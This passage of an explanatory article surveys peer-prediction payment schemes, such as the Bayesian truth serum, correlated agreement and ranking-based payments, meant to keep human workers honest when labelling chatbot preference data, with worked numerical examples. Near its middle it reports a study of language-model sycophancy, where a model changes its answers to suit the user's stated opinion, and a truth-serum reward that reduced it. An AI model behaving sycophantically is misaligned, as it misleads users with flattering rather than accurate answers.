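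To pay a worker, the requester splits the questions she shares with another worker into two halves, tabulates how often each combination of their reports occurs in each half, and multiplies the determinants of the two tables. Whatever strategy the worker uses to turn her preferences into reports multiplies each determinant, on average, by a number between −1 and 1. For example, a worker who reports A on half the pairs where she prefers B halves both determinants on average, and so earns a quarter as much. This holds whatever the other worker does, so honesty is at least as good as any other strategy even if he lies. Kong calls this property dominant truthfulness.

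The requester doesn't need to know whether the workers tend to agree, because the product of two negative determinants is also positive. Two workers with reliably opposite tastes therefore earn as much as two with the same tastes. The scheme needs twice as many questions as there are possible answers, which means four for a choice between two responses and ten for a five-point scale.

Those four questions would be a very poor basis for someone's pay, however. In the chatbot example, two honest workers would get zero about 97% of the time, one point 1.6% of the time and minus one point 1.2% of the time. They would average 0.004 points, so each point would have to be worth about $38 to cover 4 cents of effort per question. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies how the variance of such payments falls as the number of questions grows. Kong's guarantee also assumes that workers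 form their judgements without effort. When judging takes effort, no scheme of this kind can make careful work the best choice regardless of what others do, because a careful worker earns nothing extra if nobody else reads the responses.

### Correcting a noisy reference answer

Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, ask workers for probabilities on questions that do have a true answer. They treat another worker's report as an error-prone version of that answer. If the requester knows how often the errors occur, a correction to the scoring rule cancels them out on average.

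When the reference is wrong 20% of the time in either direction, the corrected payment is

$$\text{pay} = \frac{0.8\,S(\text{reference right}) - 0.2\,S(\text{reference wrong})}{0.6}$$

where *S* is what the ordinary scoring rule would pay in each case. The worker who prefers B in the chatbot example thinks there is a 31% chance that B is really better. If she says so, the corrected bridge rule pays her 39 cents when the reference says B and $1.03 when it says A. Her expected pay is 79 cents, exactly what she would expect if the requester knew the truth.

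The requester estimates the error rates from the workers' reports, which requires many questions and workers. Among questions with the same true answer, one worker's errors must also be unrelated to another's. On 14 sets of human forecasts, the method recovered forecasters' true scores better than other peer prediction schemes did.

The scheme is much better suited to comparing two conflicting medical claims than two poems. For the poems, "the truth" could only mean something like the majority's preference, so the scheme would again reward workers for predicting other people's taste instead of reporting their own.

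### Similar questions and consistent workers

These multi-question schemes assume that the questions are alike in advance, so that nothing about a question hints at its answer before the worker judges it. Suppose half the batch is coding, where A is better on 90% of pairs, and half is poetry, where B is better on 90%. A worker could report A for all the code and B for all the poems without reading any responses. She would match an honest worker 74% of the time on the same pair and 50% of the time on a random other pair. This would earn her 0.24 points a pair, while an honest worker would earn 0.18. If everyone took this shortcut, they would each earn 0.5.

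The requester can fix this particular problem by subtracting agreement only between questions of the same kind. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) gives a more general example in which correlated agreement fails because Δ differs from one question to the next. Comparisons rarely satisfy the assumption because each pair has its own two responses. Some payment rules designed for comparisons do not require it.

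Questions must also be independent, so that the answer to one doesn't help predict the answer to another. If five pairs in a row come from the same conversation, a match between answers to different questions may reflect real judgement, and the scheme will wrongly subtract it.

The proofs usually assume that each worker follows the same strategy on every question. Without this assumption, two workers who saw the pairs in the same order could report A on odd-numbered pairs and B on even-numbered ones. They would match every time on the same pair and about half the time on different pairs, earning about half a point for no work. Shnayder and colleagues show that shuffling the order separately for each worker prevents this. Shuffling does not help if workers can coordinate on something in the responses, such as length, or on a chatbot's answer.

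In principle, correlated agreement needs only two or three questions per worker if the requester already knows the signs in Δ. In practice, workers need to answer many more so that the requester can estimate the signs and so that their pay doesn't depend mostly on luck.

### Why relabelled honesty remains

If every worker in the chatbot example reports the opposite of her signal, the requester sees B on 74% of the pairs and A on 26%. Honest workers would produce the same reports if B were the better chatbot on 90% of the pairs. A payment rule that uses only the reports therefore has to pay the same in both situations.

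One outside fact is enough to tell honest labels from labels that everyone has reversed. Liu, Wang and Chen assume the requester knows which answer is right more often, and a few gold questions would also work. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider universal reversal unnatural and risky for workers, who would have to coordinate and would gain nothing by it. A badly designed form seems a more likely cause, for example if most workers think 1 means "best" on a scale where it means "worst". Under Kong's scheme, a worker earns the same even if she alone reverses all her labels, so high pay doesn't prove that her labels aren't reversed.

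### Workers who learn as they go

If honesty is an equilibrium, workers who are already honest have no reason to change, but this doesn't explain how workers would become honest. Real workers try things and see what pays. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, by Feng, Yu and Chen, studies two workers who answer a long series of two-option questions under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. In each round, each worker can report their honest answer, report the opposite, say A regardless or say B regardless.

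They first considered workers whose regret becomes negligible, meaning that in the long run these workers do about as well per question as if they had always chosen the best single option. No payment rule that depends on a fixed number of past rounds can guarantee honesty from such workers, because the two workers can agree in advance on a sequence of meaningless reports that leaves neither with significant regret.

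The result is better when both workers choose only by how much each option would have earned so far and settle on one once it is far enough ahead. Feng and colleagues proved that such workers eventually become either both honest or both reversed. Once honesty leads for both workers, they choose it more often, which increases its lead.

The theorem requires both kinds of agreement to be more common than either kind of disagreement. The chatbot example doesn't meet this condition because both workers prefer B on only 10% of pairs, while each kind of disagreement occurs on 16%. The workers in the model also form a signal every round without effort and learn what all four options would have paid. Someone who has been clicking without reading doesn't know what she would have earned by answering honestly, so she may never discover that honesty pays better.

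The requester can also learn, by adjusting the size of the payments according to how workers respond. In *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2018) do this after estimating the true answers and each worker's accuracy from all the labels. The method performed well in simulations, including with workers who adapted gradually, and its payments varied less than those of existing peer prediction schemes. But the guarantee for its estimates holds only if most workers report truthfully.

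*Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (Dong, Li and Wang, 2021) points out that if all the workers collude, the requester can't detect it from their labels alone. When the right payment is uncertain, the paper's system can pay extra for a reliable check, such as a trusted expert, though an expert is less help with questions of taste.

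## Asking each worker to predict what others will say

Most schemes that pay for agreement require workers to answer many similar questions. Miller and colleagues' forecast scheme works with a single question, but only if the requester knows what workers believe about each other's answers. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed asking workers for those beliefs. Each worker gives her own answer and predicts what share of workers will give each answer. She earns more if her answer is more common than workers predicted.

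### The two parts of the score

A worker who gives answer *k* receives an information score of

$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}$$

where *x̄ₖ* is the share of workers who gave that answer and *ȳₖ* is the average forecast of that share. The average is a geometric mean, so forecasts of 10% and 40% average out to 20%.

Suppose 40% of workers prefer the unrhymed poem and 60% the rhyming one, but everyone predicted 25% and 75%. A worker who chose the unrhymed poem scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. One who chose the rhyming poem scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22, because people expected it to be more popular than it was.

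The second part of the score rewards accurate forecasts. If *yⱼ* is the worker's own forecast for answer *j*, she gets

$$\text{prediction score} = \sum_j \bar{x}_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

This part of the score is zero if her forecast is exactly right and negative otherwise. In the example, everyone loses about 0.05, so the totals are 0.42 and −0.28. When the two parts have equal weight, as here, all the workers' scores add up to zero, so the requester has to add a fixed payment for the workers as a group to earn anything.

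### Why honesty pays, even in a minority

Suppose workers think that either 40% or 10% of people prefer the unrhymed poem, and that the two figures are equally likely. A worker who prefers it has some evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, she thinks the 40% figure is 80% likely, so she forecasts that 34% of workers will agree with her. A worker who prefers the rhyming poem thinks the 40% figure is only 40% likely, so he forecasts that 22% will choose the unrhymed one.

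The first worker knows she is probably in the minority. But she expects most workers to forecast 22%, so the average forecast should fall short of her 34%. The same reasoning applies to someone who prefers the rhyming poem. He expects 78% to agree with him, and he knows that workers who prefer the other poem will forecast only 66%.

If everyone is honest and the crowd is large, the information scores are as follows.

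| | If 40% prefer the unrhymed poem | If 10% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast for the unrhymed poem | 26% | 23% |
| Score for choosing the unrhymed poem | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| Score for choosing the rhyming poem | −0.20 | +0.16 |

A worker who prefers the unrhymed poem expects 0.17 points if she says so and −0.12 if she lies. One who prefers the rhyming poem expects 0.02 if he is honest and −0.33 if he lies. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, whereas simply paying workers for matching would lead both to choose the rhyming poem.

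A worker who reads the poems carefully also expects to score about 0.08 points more than one who reads nothing, chooses the rhyming poem and forecasts 25% for the other. If careful judgement takes effort worth 4 cents, a point has to be worth about 50 cents to make up for it.

The argument depends on people treating their own view as evidence about other people's. *Honesty via Choice-Matching* (Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues, 2019) notes that psychologists have plenty of evidence that people do this. Psychologists call it the false consensus effect, though it can be sensible reasoning.

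Workers can't gain much by colluding, either. If they all choose the rhyming poem and forecast 100% for it, everyone scores zero. No other equilibrium gives a higher information score than honesty, although workers would earn just as much if they all reversed their labels.

### Picking the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec and others later used the same comparison to choose between answers to factual questions. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% say yes even though it isn't. Those who say yes expect 90% to say yes, and those who say no expect 60% to. The average forecast is 78%, above the actual 60%, so the surprisingly popular answer is "no", which is correct.

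This could help a requester decide between two conflicting medical claims, but using it for the poems would be a mistake. If 40% of workers prefer the unrhymed poem, the reward model should learn that 40% prefer it, however surprising that is.

### Shared beliefs and large crowds

The workers in the poem example start with the same beliefs and differ only in which poem they like. Suppose instead that one of them has seen the results for many similar poems and knows that 40% prefer the unrhymed one. If the others still forecast 26% on average, she earns 0.42 points for choosing it and loses 0.20 for choosing the rhyming one, whichever she prefers. An experienced worker may therefore have good reason to lie.

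If everyone knows how opinion divides, the incentive disappears. When workers know that a pair splits 70 to 30, they all forecast the split correctly, so both answers score zero. A worker then has no reason to read the responses or to report her real preference.

Another problem arises when workers can't guess the crowd's opinion. If they all enter 50%, the majority on the 70-to-30 pair scores 0.34 and the minority scores −0.51, so the scheme pays workers for agreeing with the majority.

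Prelec's guarantee also requires a large crowd, and how large depends on beliefs that the requester doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014, a corrected version of a 2012 paper) gives an example with three workers, restated here for preference labels. The workers think there is a 70% chance that 80% of people prefer response A, and a 30% chance that only 10% do. A worker who prefers A expects to lose 0.45 points if she is honest and to gain 0.30 if she reports B. In a very large crowd, she would expect to gain 0.19 by being honest and to lose 0.24 by reporting B.

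The problem is that with three workers, each step of the calculation counts only one other person's answer, adjusted to avoid shares of zero. If that person chose A, the formula puts A's share at 67%. His forecast was 76%, so A appears less popular than he predicted, even though he chose it.

### A version for three workers

Witkowski and Parkes's robust version still asks each worker for a label and a forecast, but it works for any group of three or more, provided there are only two possible answers. To score a worker's label, the requester takes a second worker's forecast for A and raises it if the first worker chose A or lowers it if she chose B. The size of the change is the distance from the forecast to 0 or 100%, whichever is closer. The requester then uses the bridge rule to score the adjusted forecast against a third worker's answer. The first worker's own forecast earns a separate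 payment under the same rule.

In the poem example, suppose the second worker forecasts 22% for the unrhymed poem. The forecast is changed to 44% if the first worker chooses that poem and to 0 if she doesn't. The original 22% shows that the second worker prefers the rhyming poem. If a first worker who prefers the unrhymed poem knew this, she would put the chance that the third worker agrees with her at about 32%. That is closer to 44% than to 0, so she would expect 77 cents for answering honestly and 68 for lying.

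Payments under this version can't be negative, whereas under the original a forecast of 0 or 100% can lead to an unlimited loss. But workers again have a reason to collude, since they each get the maximum payment if they all choose the same response and forecast 100% for it. With four or more workers, the requester can remove this incentive by fixing the total budget, scoring all but one randomly chosen worker, and giving that worker whatever remains. No other equilibrium then pays more than honesty. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the robust version to more than two answers.

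### Choice matching

Choice matching replaces the information score with a payment rule that is easier to explain. A worker's pay is a weighted average of her own forecast score and the average forecast score of the other workers who gave the same answer. Any proper scoring rule can be used to score the forecasts. She gets nothing if any of the possible answers was chosen by none of the other workers.

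The worker who prefers the unrhymed poem thinks 34% is the best forecast for it. She expects others who prefer it to forecast 34% too, and those who prefer the rhyming one to forecast 22%. She therefore wants the requester to group her with people who share her taste, which will happen if she answers honestly.

Not everyone has to make a forecast. The method needs at least two more forecasters than there are possible answers, so a choice between two responses needs at least four. Everyone else can just give a label and receive the average forecast score of the forecasters who chose the same one. This avoids most of the forecasts when 200 people label the same pair, but it doesn't help when only three do.

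The requirement that each answer be chosen by at least one worker also causes problems on easy pairs. If 95% of people prefer one response and ten workers label the pair, a worker's nine colleagues all choose the same response about 63% of the time. She then earns nothing, however carefully she judged.

Cvitanić and colleagues warn that workers may also misreport their answers to join a group they expect to forecast better. Their example is a survey about occupations, in which someone might claim to be a labour economist. In preference labelling, a worker could gain by choosing the response she thinks the best-informed people prefer.

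They also describe a version that needs no forecasts. People rate a trial product and choose one existing product from a list. Each person then receives either the product she chose or the one chosen by someone who gave the same rating. This works if people who rate the trial product alike also like the same existing products. A requester would need to find a similar link between which chatbot responses workers prefer and which prizes they want.

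### Bayesian markets

*Bayesian markets to elicit private information* (Baillon, 2017) replaces the forecast with a decision to buy or sell. Suppose the question is whether the worker prefers the unrhymed poem, and an asset will pay one cent for every percentage point of "yes" answers. After she answers, a computer draws a price between 0 and 100 cents. She can buy the asset at that price if she said yes, or sell it at that price if she said no.

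At a price of 28 cents, a worker who prefers the unrhymed poem wants to buy the asset because she expects it to pay 34 cents. A worker who prefers the rhyming poem expects it to pay 22 cents, so she wants to sell. Both trade with the requester, and each expects to gain 6 cents.

The requester trades with one side only if most people on the other side also want to trade. Without this condition, a worker could say no regardless of her taste and sell whenever the price was high. But at 60 cents, nobody who honestly said yes wants to buy, so the requester won't buy from anyone who said no. Trades happen only at prices between 22 and 34 cents, where a worker can profit only by answering honestly. If everyone gives the same answer, there are no trades and nobody earns anything.

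Workers don't have to state a percentage, and they can easily check their pay. But the scheme handles only two answers, and people can lose money. If only 10% prefer the unrhymed poem, someone who bought at 28 cents loses 18 cents. For small groups, Baillon bases the asset's value on the answers of three other people chosen at random and cancels the trade if all three give the same answer, so the scheme needs at least four participants.

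The incentives can be very weak when the two groups have similar beliefs. In the poem example, trades happen at only 12% of possible prices, so an honest worker expects to earn 0.7 cents a pair. To cover 4 cents of effort, the asset's maximum value would have to be nearly $13 instead of $1. Choice matching needs about the same amount at stake if it weights the two forecast scores equally and subtracts the squared error from the maximum payment. A requester running a market could draw most prices from a narrower range, but would need some knowledge of workers' beliefs to choose that range.

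Baillon also warns against using these markets with people who see themselves as fundamentally different from others, such as those with unusual tastes or political views. They may expect their own answer to be rarer than other people expect it to be, which reverses the incentive to answer honestly. *Simple bets to elicit private signals* (Baillon and Xu, 2021) proposes betting instead on how an item's rating will compare with that of a random item.

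### Using forecasts for preference labels

The extra time is probably affordable. If a forecast takes ten seconds and workers earn $15 an hour, it adds about 4 cents to the cost of a label. The difficulty of the task is a bigger concern. Baillon notes that many people find it hard to predict percentages, and that most applications of the truth serum didn't even explain the payment rule, so participants had to trust that honest answers would earn them more.

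Rankings are much harder to forecast, because four responses can be ranked in 24 orders. Hosseini and colleagues therefore asked the 720 Mechanical Turk workers in their study only for simpler predictions, such as which option or order would be the most common. Workers had to pass a tutorial before using each format. These forecasts helped recover correct rankings, but the bonus depended on workers remembering their own last answer, so the study doesn't show that paying for forecasts makes people honest.

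The greatest obstacle is probably the need for many workers per pair. In Anthropic's 2022 project, workers compared replies within their own conversations, so they had no other workers' answers to predict. A requester could have many people label a sample of the pairs and ask for forecasts only on those, after the workers had submitted their labels. But in a job with 10,000 pairs and one label each, getting 30 labels on 5% of the pairs would take 15,000 labels. If workers couldn't tell which pairs were in the sample, the payment per point would also have to be 20 times higher to give the same incentive, or about $10 in the poem example.

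The truth serum is better suited to asking hundreds of people a few dozen questions about values, such as how a chatbot should discuss assisted dying. Even on these questions, workers with strong political views may disagree widely about what others think. For ordinary comparisons, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, prefer a payment calculated from the labels alone.

No published project appears to have used the truth serum to pay for human preference labels. The closest use in AI is in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which replaces the workers with 64 responses sampled from the same language model. Each response contains an answer to a true-or-false question and a prediction of the percentage of people who would say "true". The model is then trained with the truth serum score as the reward, to reduce sycophancy,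 a model's tendency to change its answers to suit the user's stated opinion.

After training, the main model tested changed 4% of its answers under pressure from the user, down from 23%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Three of the four other models showed little change on the same questions.

The honesty incentive may not explain the improvement. Rewarding only the forecasts worked nearly as well, even though the forecast part of the score doesn't depend on the model's own answer. Mytsyk and colleagues could not explain this result. The robust version, which has the stronger guarantee for small groups, did not significantly reduce sycophancy.

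## Payments designed for comparisons and rankings

Schemes that subtract agreement across different questions don't suit comparisons well, because the answer to one comparison often helps predict the answer to another. Suppose a chatbot has written three responses, X, Y and Z, to the question about introducing a dog to a cat, and all six possible orders of quality are equally likely. A worker who finds that X is better than Y has also learned that X is probably a good response, so the chance that X is better than Z rises from one in two to two in three.

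When two comparisons share a response, a worker's pay under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can depend on the order in which the form lists the responses. Suppose the rule pays her a point if her answer on X against Y matches another worker's answer on the same pair, and subtracts a point if it matches another worker's answer on X against Z. Two answers match if both workers chose the response listed first or both chose the one listed second. Suppose also that nobody makes mistakes and that every ranking of the three responses is equally likely. She then always earns the first point. If the form lists X first in both pairs, she loses a point two-thirds of the time, so she earns a third of a point on average. If it lists Z before X in the second pair, she loses a point only a third of the time and earns two-thirds of a point on average.

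Chen and colleagues, in *Carrot and Stick*, use the link between comparisons to check the labels.

### Strong stochastic transitivity

Their payment relies on an old assumption from psychology called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose workers usually prefer X to Y and usually prefer Y to Z. Then they should prefer X to Z more reliably than either:

$$P(X \text{ beats } Z) > \max\{P(X \text{ beats } Y),\; P(Y \text{ beats } Z)\}$$

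The assumption is that if X beats Y 60% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time, X beats Z more than 70% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this because the gaps between items' scores add up. If X scores 1 point above Y and Y scores 1 point above Z, X has a 73% chance of beating Y, Y has the same chance of beating Z, and X has an 88% chance of beating Z. The assumption also holds in Thurstone's model, where workers perceive each item's quality with a bell-shaped error, and in Mallows's model, where each worker's ranking is a true ranking with random errors.

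### The bonus-penalty payment

A worker compares X with Y. The requester finds one peer who compared Z with Y and another who compared Z with X. The worker's pay in points is

$$2\,\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{she matches the peer on } Z, Y] - \mathbf{1}[\text{she matches the peer on } Z, X]\big)$$

where a match again means that both chose the first-named response or both chose the second. If she chooses X, she is in effect betting that Y is weak and X is strong. She gains 2 points if the first peer says Z beats Y and loses 2 if the second says Z beats X.

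Suppose she prefers X and nobody makes mistakes. Three orders of quality are then possible, all equally likely.

| Order, best first | First peer chooses | Second peer chooses | Pay for choosing X | Pay for choosing Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Z, Y | Z | X | +2 | −2 |
| Z, X, Y | Z | Z | 0 | 0 |
| X, Y, Z | Y | X | 0 | 0 |

On average, a worker earns 2/3 of a point by answering honestly, loses 2/3 by lying, and earns zero by flipping a coin. If every worker independently gets 20% of comparisons wrong, an honest worker's average falls to 2/3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.24 points, because her own errors and her peers' errors each multiply it by 0.6.

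A point must then be worth about 17 cents to cover 4 cents of effort. Luck still matters, though less than in the two-chatbot example. Over 100 independent comparisons, an honest worker averages 24 points with a standard deviation of about 13, so her total is below zero about 3% of the time. The requester can rule out negative pay by adding 2 points to every payment, which raises the cost of each label by about 33 cents.

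The table shows a simpler way to explain the rule to workers. A worker gains or loses points only when her two peers' labels place Z between X and Y. She earns 2 points if her label fits the ranking their labels imply, and loses 2 if it creates a cycle, such as Y beating X, X beating Z and Z beating Y. Chen and colleagues prove that when the peers are honest, the label with the highest expected pay is the one least likely to create a cycle.

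### Why honesty pays

The proof relies on a property that Chen and colleagues call uniform dominance. It requires that, whichever response a worker prefers, the peer she is paid to match is more likely to agree with her than the peer she is charged for matching. When this holds and the peers are honest, an honest label earns money on average and a false one loses the same amount.

Strong transitivity is enough because it implies that if X really is better than Y, Z wins more often against Y than against X.

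- If Z's quality lies between the two, it usually beats Y and usually loses to X.
- If Z is the best, it beats Y more often than it beats X, because strong transitivity makes the wider gap more reliable.
- If Z is the worst, X beats it more often than Y does, so Z still does better against Y.

Averaging over the possible orders gives uniform dominance, provided nothing favours one of the responses in advance.

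A weaker assumption, that X merely beats Z more than half the time, is not enough. Chen and colleagues give an example in which workers choose correctly 90% of the time between neighbours in quality but only 60% of the time between the best and the worst. This might happen if the neighbours are drafts of the same answer, which are easy to compare line by line. In this example, an honest worker would lose 0.21 points on average, while a liar would gain 0.21.

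When the stronger assumption holds, honesty is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium in which all workers use the same strategy pays more. Workers whose labels are unrelated to the responses earn zero on average, while workers who all reverse their labels earn as much as honest workers. Equilibria in which workers use different strategies might pay more, but Chen and colleagues think they would take too much coordination to arise naturally. They also show that the only payments that work for every trio of labels with uniform dominance are this one and versions of it that rescale the payment or add an amount that depends only on the peers' labels.

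The payment requires extra comparisons, because each pair on the requester's list needs a third response and labels comparing that response with each of the first two. Chen and colleagues show how to arrange this with at most six times as many comparisons, counting X against Y and Y against X separately. If the requester shuffles which response appears first, one label can serve for both orders, and three labels, one on each pair, are enough to score all three workers. The requester can also train on the extra labels.

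### Tests on sushi and music

Chen and colleagues calculated what the payment would have given people in a survey where 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. To fit the theory's assumptions, they limited their main test to 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had grown up mostly in the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other women at random, calculated the payment as if everyone's ranking were honest, and averaged over 100 draws.

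The women earned 0.137 points on average, and 76% had a positive average. When the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones, only about half had a positive average. The results for all 5,000 people were almost the same, at 0.138 points and 78.5%. Strong transitivity held for only 69% of the possible trios of sushi in the main group, so the payment evidently works despite some violations.

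Many of the women with negative averages were probably just unlucky. A single payment has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so the average of 100 payments has a standard deviation of about 0.13, nearly as large as the mean payment.

Nobody in the survey received these payments, so the test can't show that they make people honest. It also compares honest answers only with random ones, and a worker who wanted more money could earn more than random answers would bring. Someone who knows which kinds of sushi are popular can expect to earn the most by always choosing the more popular one, even when she prefers the other.

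The same formula works wherever the requester can find one peer who is more likely to agree with a worker than another peer is. On Last.fm, a music site, friends tend to like the same artists. Chen and colleagues took 1,892 users and calculated what each would have earned on the question "do you listen to Lady Gaga?" if paid for matching a friend and charged for matching a non-friend. Honest users would have earned 0.37 points on average, and about 76% would have had positive pay. A user who answered at random while everyone else was honest would have averaged nearly zero. For the Beatles, honest users would have averaged only 0.137 points, and 68.5% would have had positive pay, which suggests that Beatles fans were more spread out among the site's groups of friends.

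### Paying for agreement between rankings

A worker who ranks four responses makes six comparisons at once. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay her according to how many of these agree with a peer's. Her score is the number of pairs both workers put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders. If there are *M* responses, this is

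$$\frac{M(M-1)}{2} - 2d$$

where *d*, the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs in opposite orders. Suppose one worker ranks four responses W, X, Y, Z and the other ranks them W, Y, X, Z. They disagree only about X and Y, so each scores 6 − 2 = 4 points.

A version of the payment lets workers report only their top choices. If each worker names the best two of four responses, they score 4 points if they name the same two, 0 if they have one in common and −4 if they have none.

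This is a form of output agreement, which failed in the two-chatbot example because workers knew that chatbot A was usually better. If a single model wrote both responses and the worker has no reason to favour either before reading, her own judgement is her best guide to her peer's. If each of them is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of pairs. With one point for a match and minus one for a mismatch, an honest worker earns 0.36 points on average, and a worker who lies loses 0.36. To cover 4 cents of effort, a match has to pay about 22 cents more than a mismatch.

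Over 100 pairs, an honest worker averages 36 points with a standard deviation of about 9. This is a clearer signal than under the bonus-penalty payment, where the average is 24 and the standard deviation is 13. But a second worker has to judge the same pair, whereas the bonus-penalty payment can use labels on related pairs.

Under the assumption that Chen and colleagues call Bayesian stochastic order consistency, the items are interchangeable before anyone reads them, and workers judge an item by its quality, not by its name or position. The assumption also requires that any set of impressions a worker might form in which the better of two items comes out ahead be at least as likely as the same impressions with the two items swapped. It implies that, whatever a worker has noticed about the items, she should expect a peer to agree with each of her comparisons more often than not.

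The Thurstone and Mallows models satisfy these conditions. The conditions also allow workers to differ in accuracy, which the theory behind the bonus-penalty payment doesn't. But the swap condition is stricter than strong transitivity. For example, if workers occasionally make very large errors, comparisons can be strongly transitive even though some impressions are more likely with the items swapped.

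### When a good average isn't enough

Most guarantees for peer prediction concern a worker's average score. This may not reassure a worker who dislikes risk, receives a bonus only above a pass mark, or loses access to the platform if her score falls too low. In the two-chatbot example, under correlated agreement with only two questions, a worker who always reports A scores zero. An honest worker averages slightly more but has a 5% chance of scoring −1, the lowest possible score. If she would lose the job for scoring −1, she may prefer to always report A.

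A scheme called the peer truth serum creates the opposite temptation because it pays more for matching on a rare answer. In the same example, honest workers report B on 26% of pairs, so a match on B pays 1/0.26, or 3.85 points, and a match on A pays 1/0.74, or 1.35. Honest reporting earns the highest average payment. But a worker who always reports B gets the larger payment 26% of the time, compared with 10% for an honest worker, so she has a reason to lie if only the larger payment earns a bonus.

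*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard. If her peers are honest, a worker must be at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance. Honesty is then the best strategy for any worker who prefers higher scores to lower ones, regardless of her attitude to risk or the pass mark the requester sets.

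One way to meet the standard is a lottery, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already suggested for cautious workers. The requester turns each worker's score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. There are only two outcomes, so whatever raises her average score also gives her the better lottery. But a single lottery loses much of the benefit of asking many questions. With 100 questions and simple matching, a single lottery makes the result ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Holding a separate lottery for each small group of questions recovers part of the loss.

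Zhang and colleagues avoid lotteries with a scheme called enforced agreement, for questions with two possible answers. The requester decides in advance how many of each answer every worker's list will contain. If a worker gives too many of one answer, the requester changes some of them at random, for scoring only, and then pays for matches.

Suppose the two-chatbot example has 100 pairs and the requester requires 50 A labels and 50 B labels. An honest worker reports A on about 74 pairs, so the requester changes 24 of these to B. Her final list matches an honest peer's on about 54 pairs. If she reports A every time, the requester changes 50 labels at random and she matches on about 50. If the requester instead requires 74 A labels and 26 B labels, she matches on about 68 pairs by reporting honestly and about 62 by always reporting A.

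Zhang and colleagues prove that when there are two possible answers, honesty is stochastically dominant if a peer is more likely to give an answer when the worker's own signal is that answer. This holds whatever numbers the requester chooses. With three or more answers, honesty can still have the highest average payment, but it is no longer guaranteed to be stochastically dominant. The scheme also treats the questions as alike in advance, so it suits a long series of A-or-B questions better than comparisons with different responses each time.

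In simulations based on real labels for chemical compounds, Zhang and colleagues combined enforced agreement with a bonus for scores above the 75th percentile. This combination was the cheapest way to get a given level of effort, and it beat every linear payment scheme they tried. Its advantage was larger when the requester wanted more effort.

The Kendall tau payment meets the same standard for rankings, without lotteries or fixed numbers. Chen and colleagues prove this by turning a false ranking into the honest one through swaps between neighbouring items, as in the bubble sort algorithm. Each swap changes only one comparison and raises the worker's chance of reaching any given score, because her peers are more likely to agree with the honest order.

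If workers rank different subsets of the responses, the requester has to score each worker against one randomly chosen peer. Adding up scores from several peers can break the guarantee. In one example, a worker ranks three items, and three peers, two accurate and one nearly random, each compare a different pair. An honest worker is then more likely to get the lowest possible score than one who swaps her top two items.

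### Coordination and the simulations

Dominance holds only if the peers are honest. Workers who all submit the same fixed ranking agree perfectly and earn the maximum payment. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest hiding anything that workers could use to coordinate on a ranking. For RLHF, they propose shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each worker. If workers can then rank the responses only by quality, no strategy pays more on average than honesty, and only completely reversing the honest ranking pays as much.

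Shuffling takes almost no effort. Rephrasing is harder to recommend, since workers often have to judge the wording itself, as with a poem. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that workers might all rank the items by a superficial cue instead of their quality, as when reviewers go by the author's institution, and that their payment would not work as well then.

In the main simulations, 25 workers ranked 30 items under the Thurstone and Mallows models. Honest workers were more likely to reach any given payment than workers who ranked at random. In further tests, honesty also did better than partly shuffling the ranking, reversing it or submitting a fixed one. Under the Thurstone model, as the number of items grew, the payment responded more strongly to a worker's accuracy, relative to the payment's random variation, than any of the six alternatives tested, including enforced agreement and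 the bonus-penalty payment.

They also used the sushi rankings, with 25 people at a time. People's real rankings generally earned more than altered ones, but not at every payment level. Adding more random swaps to one person's ranking steadily lowered that person's average pay. As in the earlier sushi test, the payments were calculated from rankings people gave for other reasons, so the results don't show how workers would respond to being paid this way. They do show that the score tracks the quality of a ranking, so a requester could also use it to decide whom to rehire.

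### How well RLHF fits the assumptions

The bonus-penalty payment needs a third response to each prompt, but the usual preference dataset has only two. A response to another prompt can't take its place, because workers can't sensibly compare, for example, advice about cats with a poem. The requester can generate a third response very cheaply, but workers then have to read it and label the additional pairs. With only two responses, the Kendall tau payment becomes ordinary pay for matching another worker's label, so a second worker has to label every pair. A requester who already has several workers rank four or more responses to each prompt can use either payment at little extra cost.

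Both payments also require that nothing distinguishes the responses in advance. Cai and Li (2025) point out in *Users as Annotators* that this is true of two responses drawn at random from the same model, the standard setup, but usually not of responses from two different models. Suppose a requester compares one response from a new model with two from an old one. The new response is the best of the three 85% of the time, second best 10% of the time and worst 5% of the time, so it beats each old response 90% of the time. Workers know this and make errors on 20% of comparisons.

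Suppose the bonus-penalty payment uses the second old response as the third item. A worker who prefers an old response to the new one then loses 0.30 points on average by saying so and gains 0.30 by lying. Someone who always chooses the new response without reading anything earns 0.48 points, compared with 0.32 for honest work. Hiding which model wrote which response helps only if workers can't recognise the models by their style.

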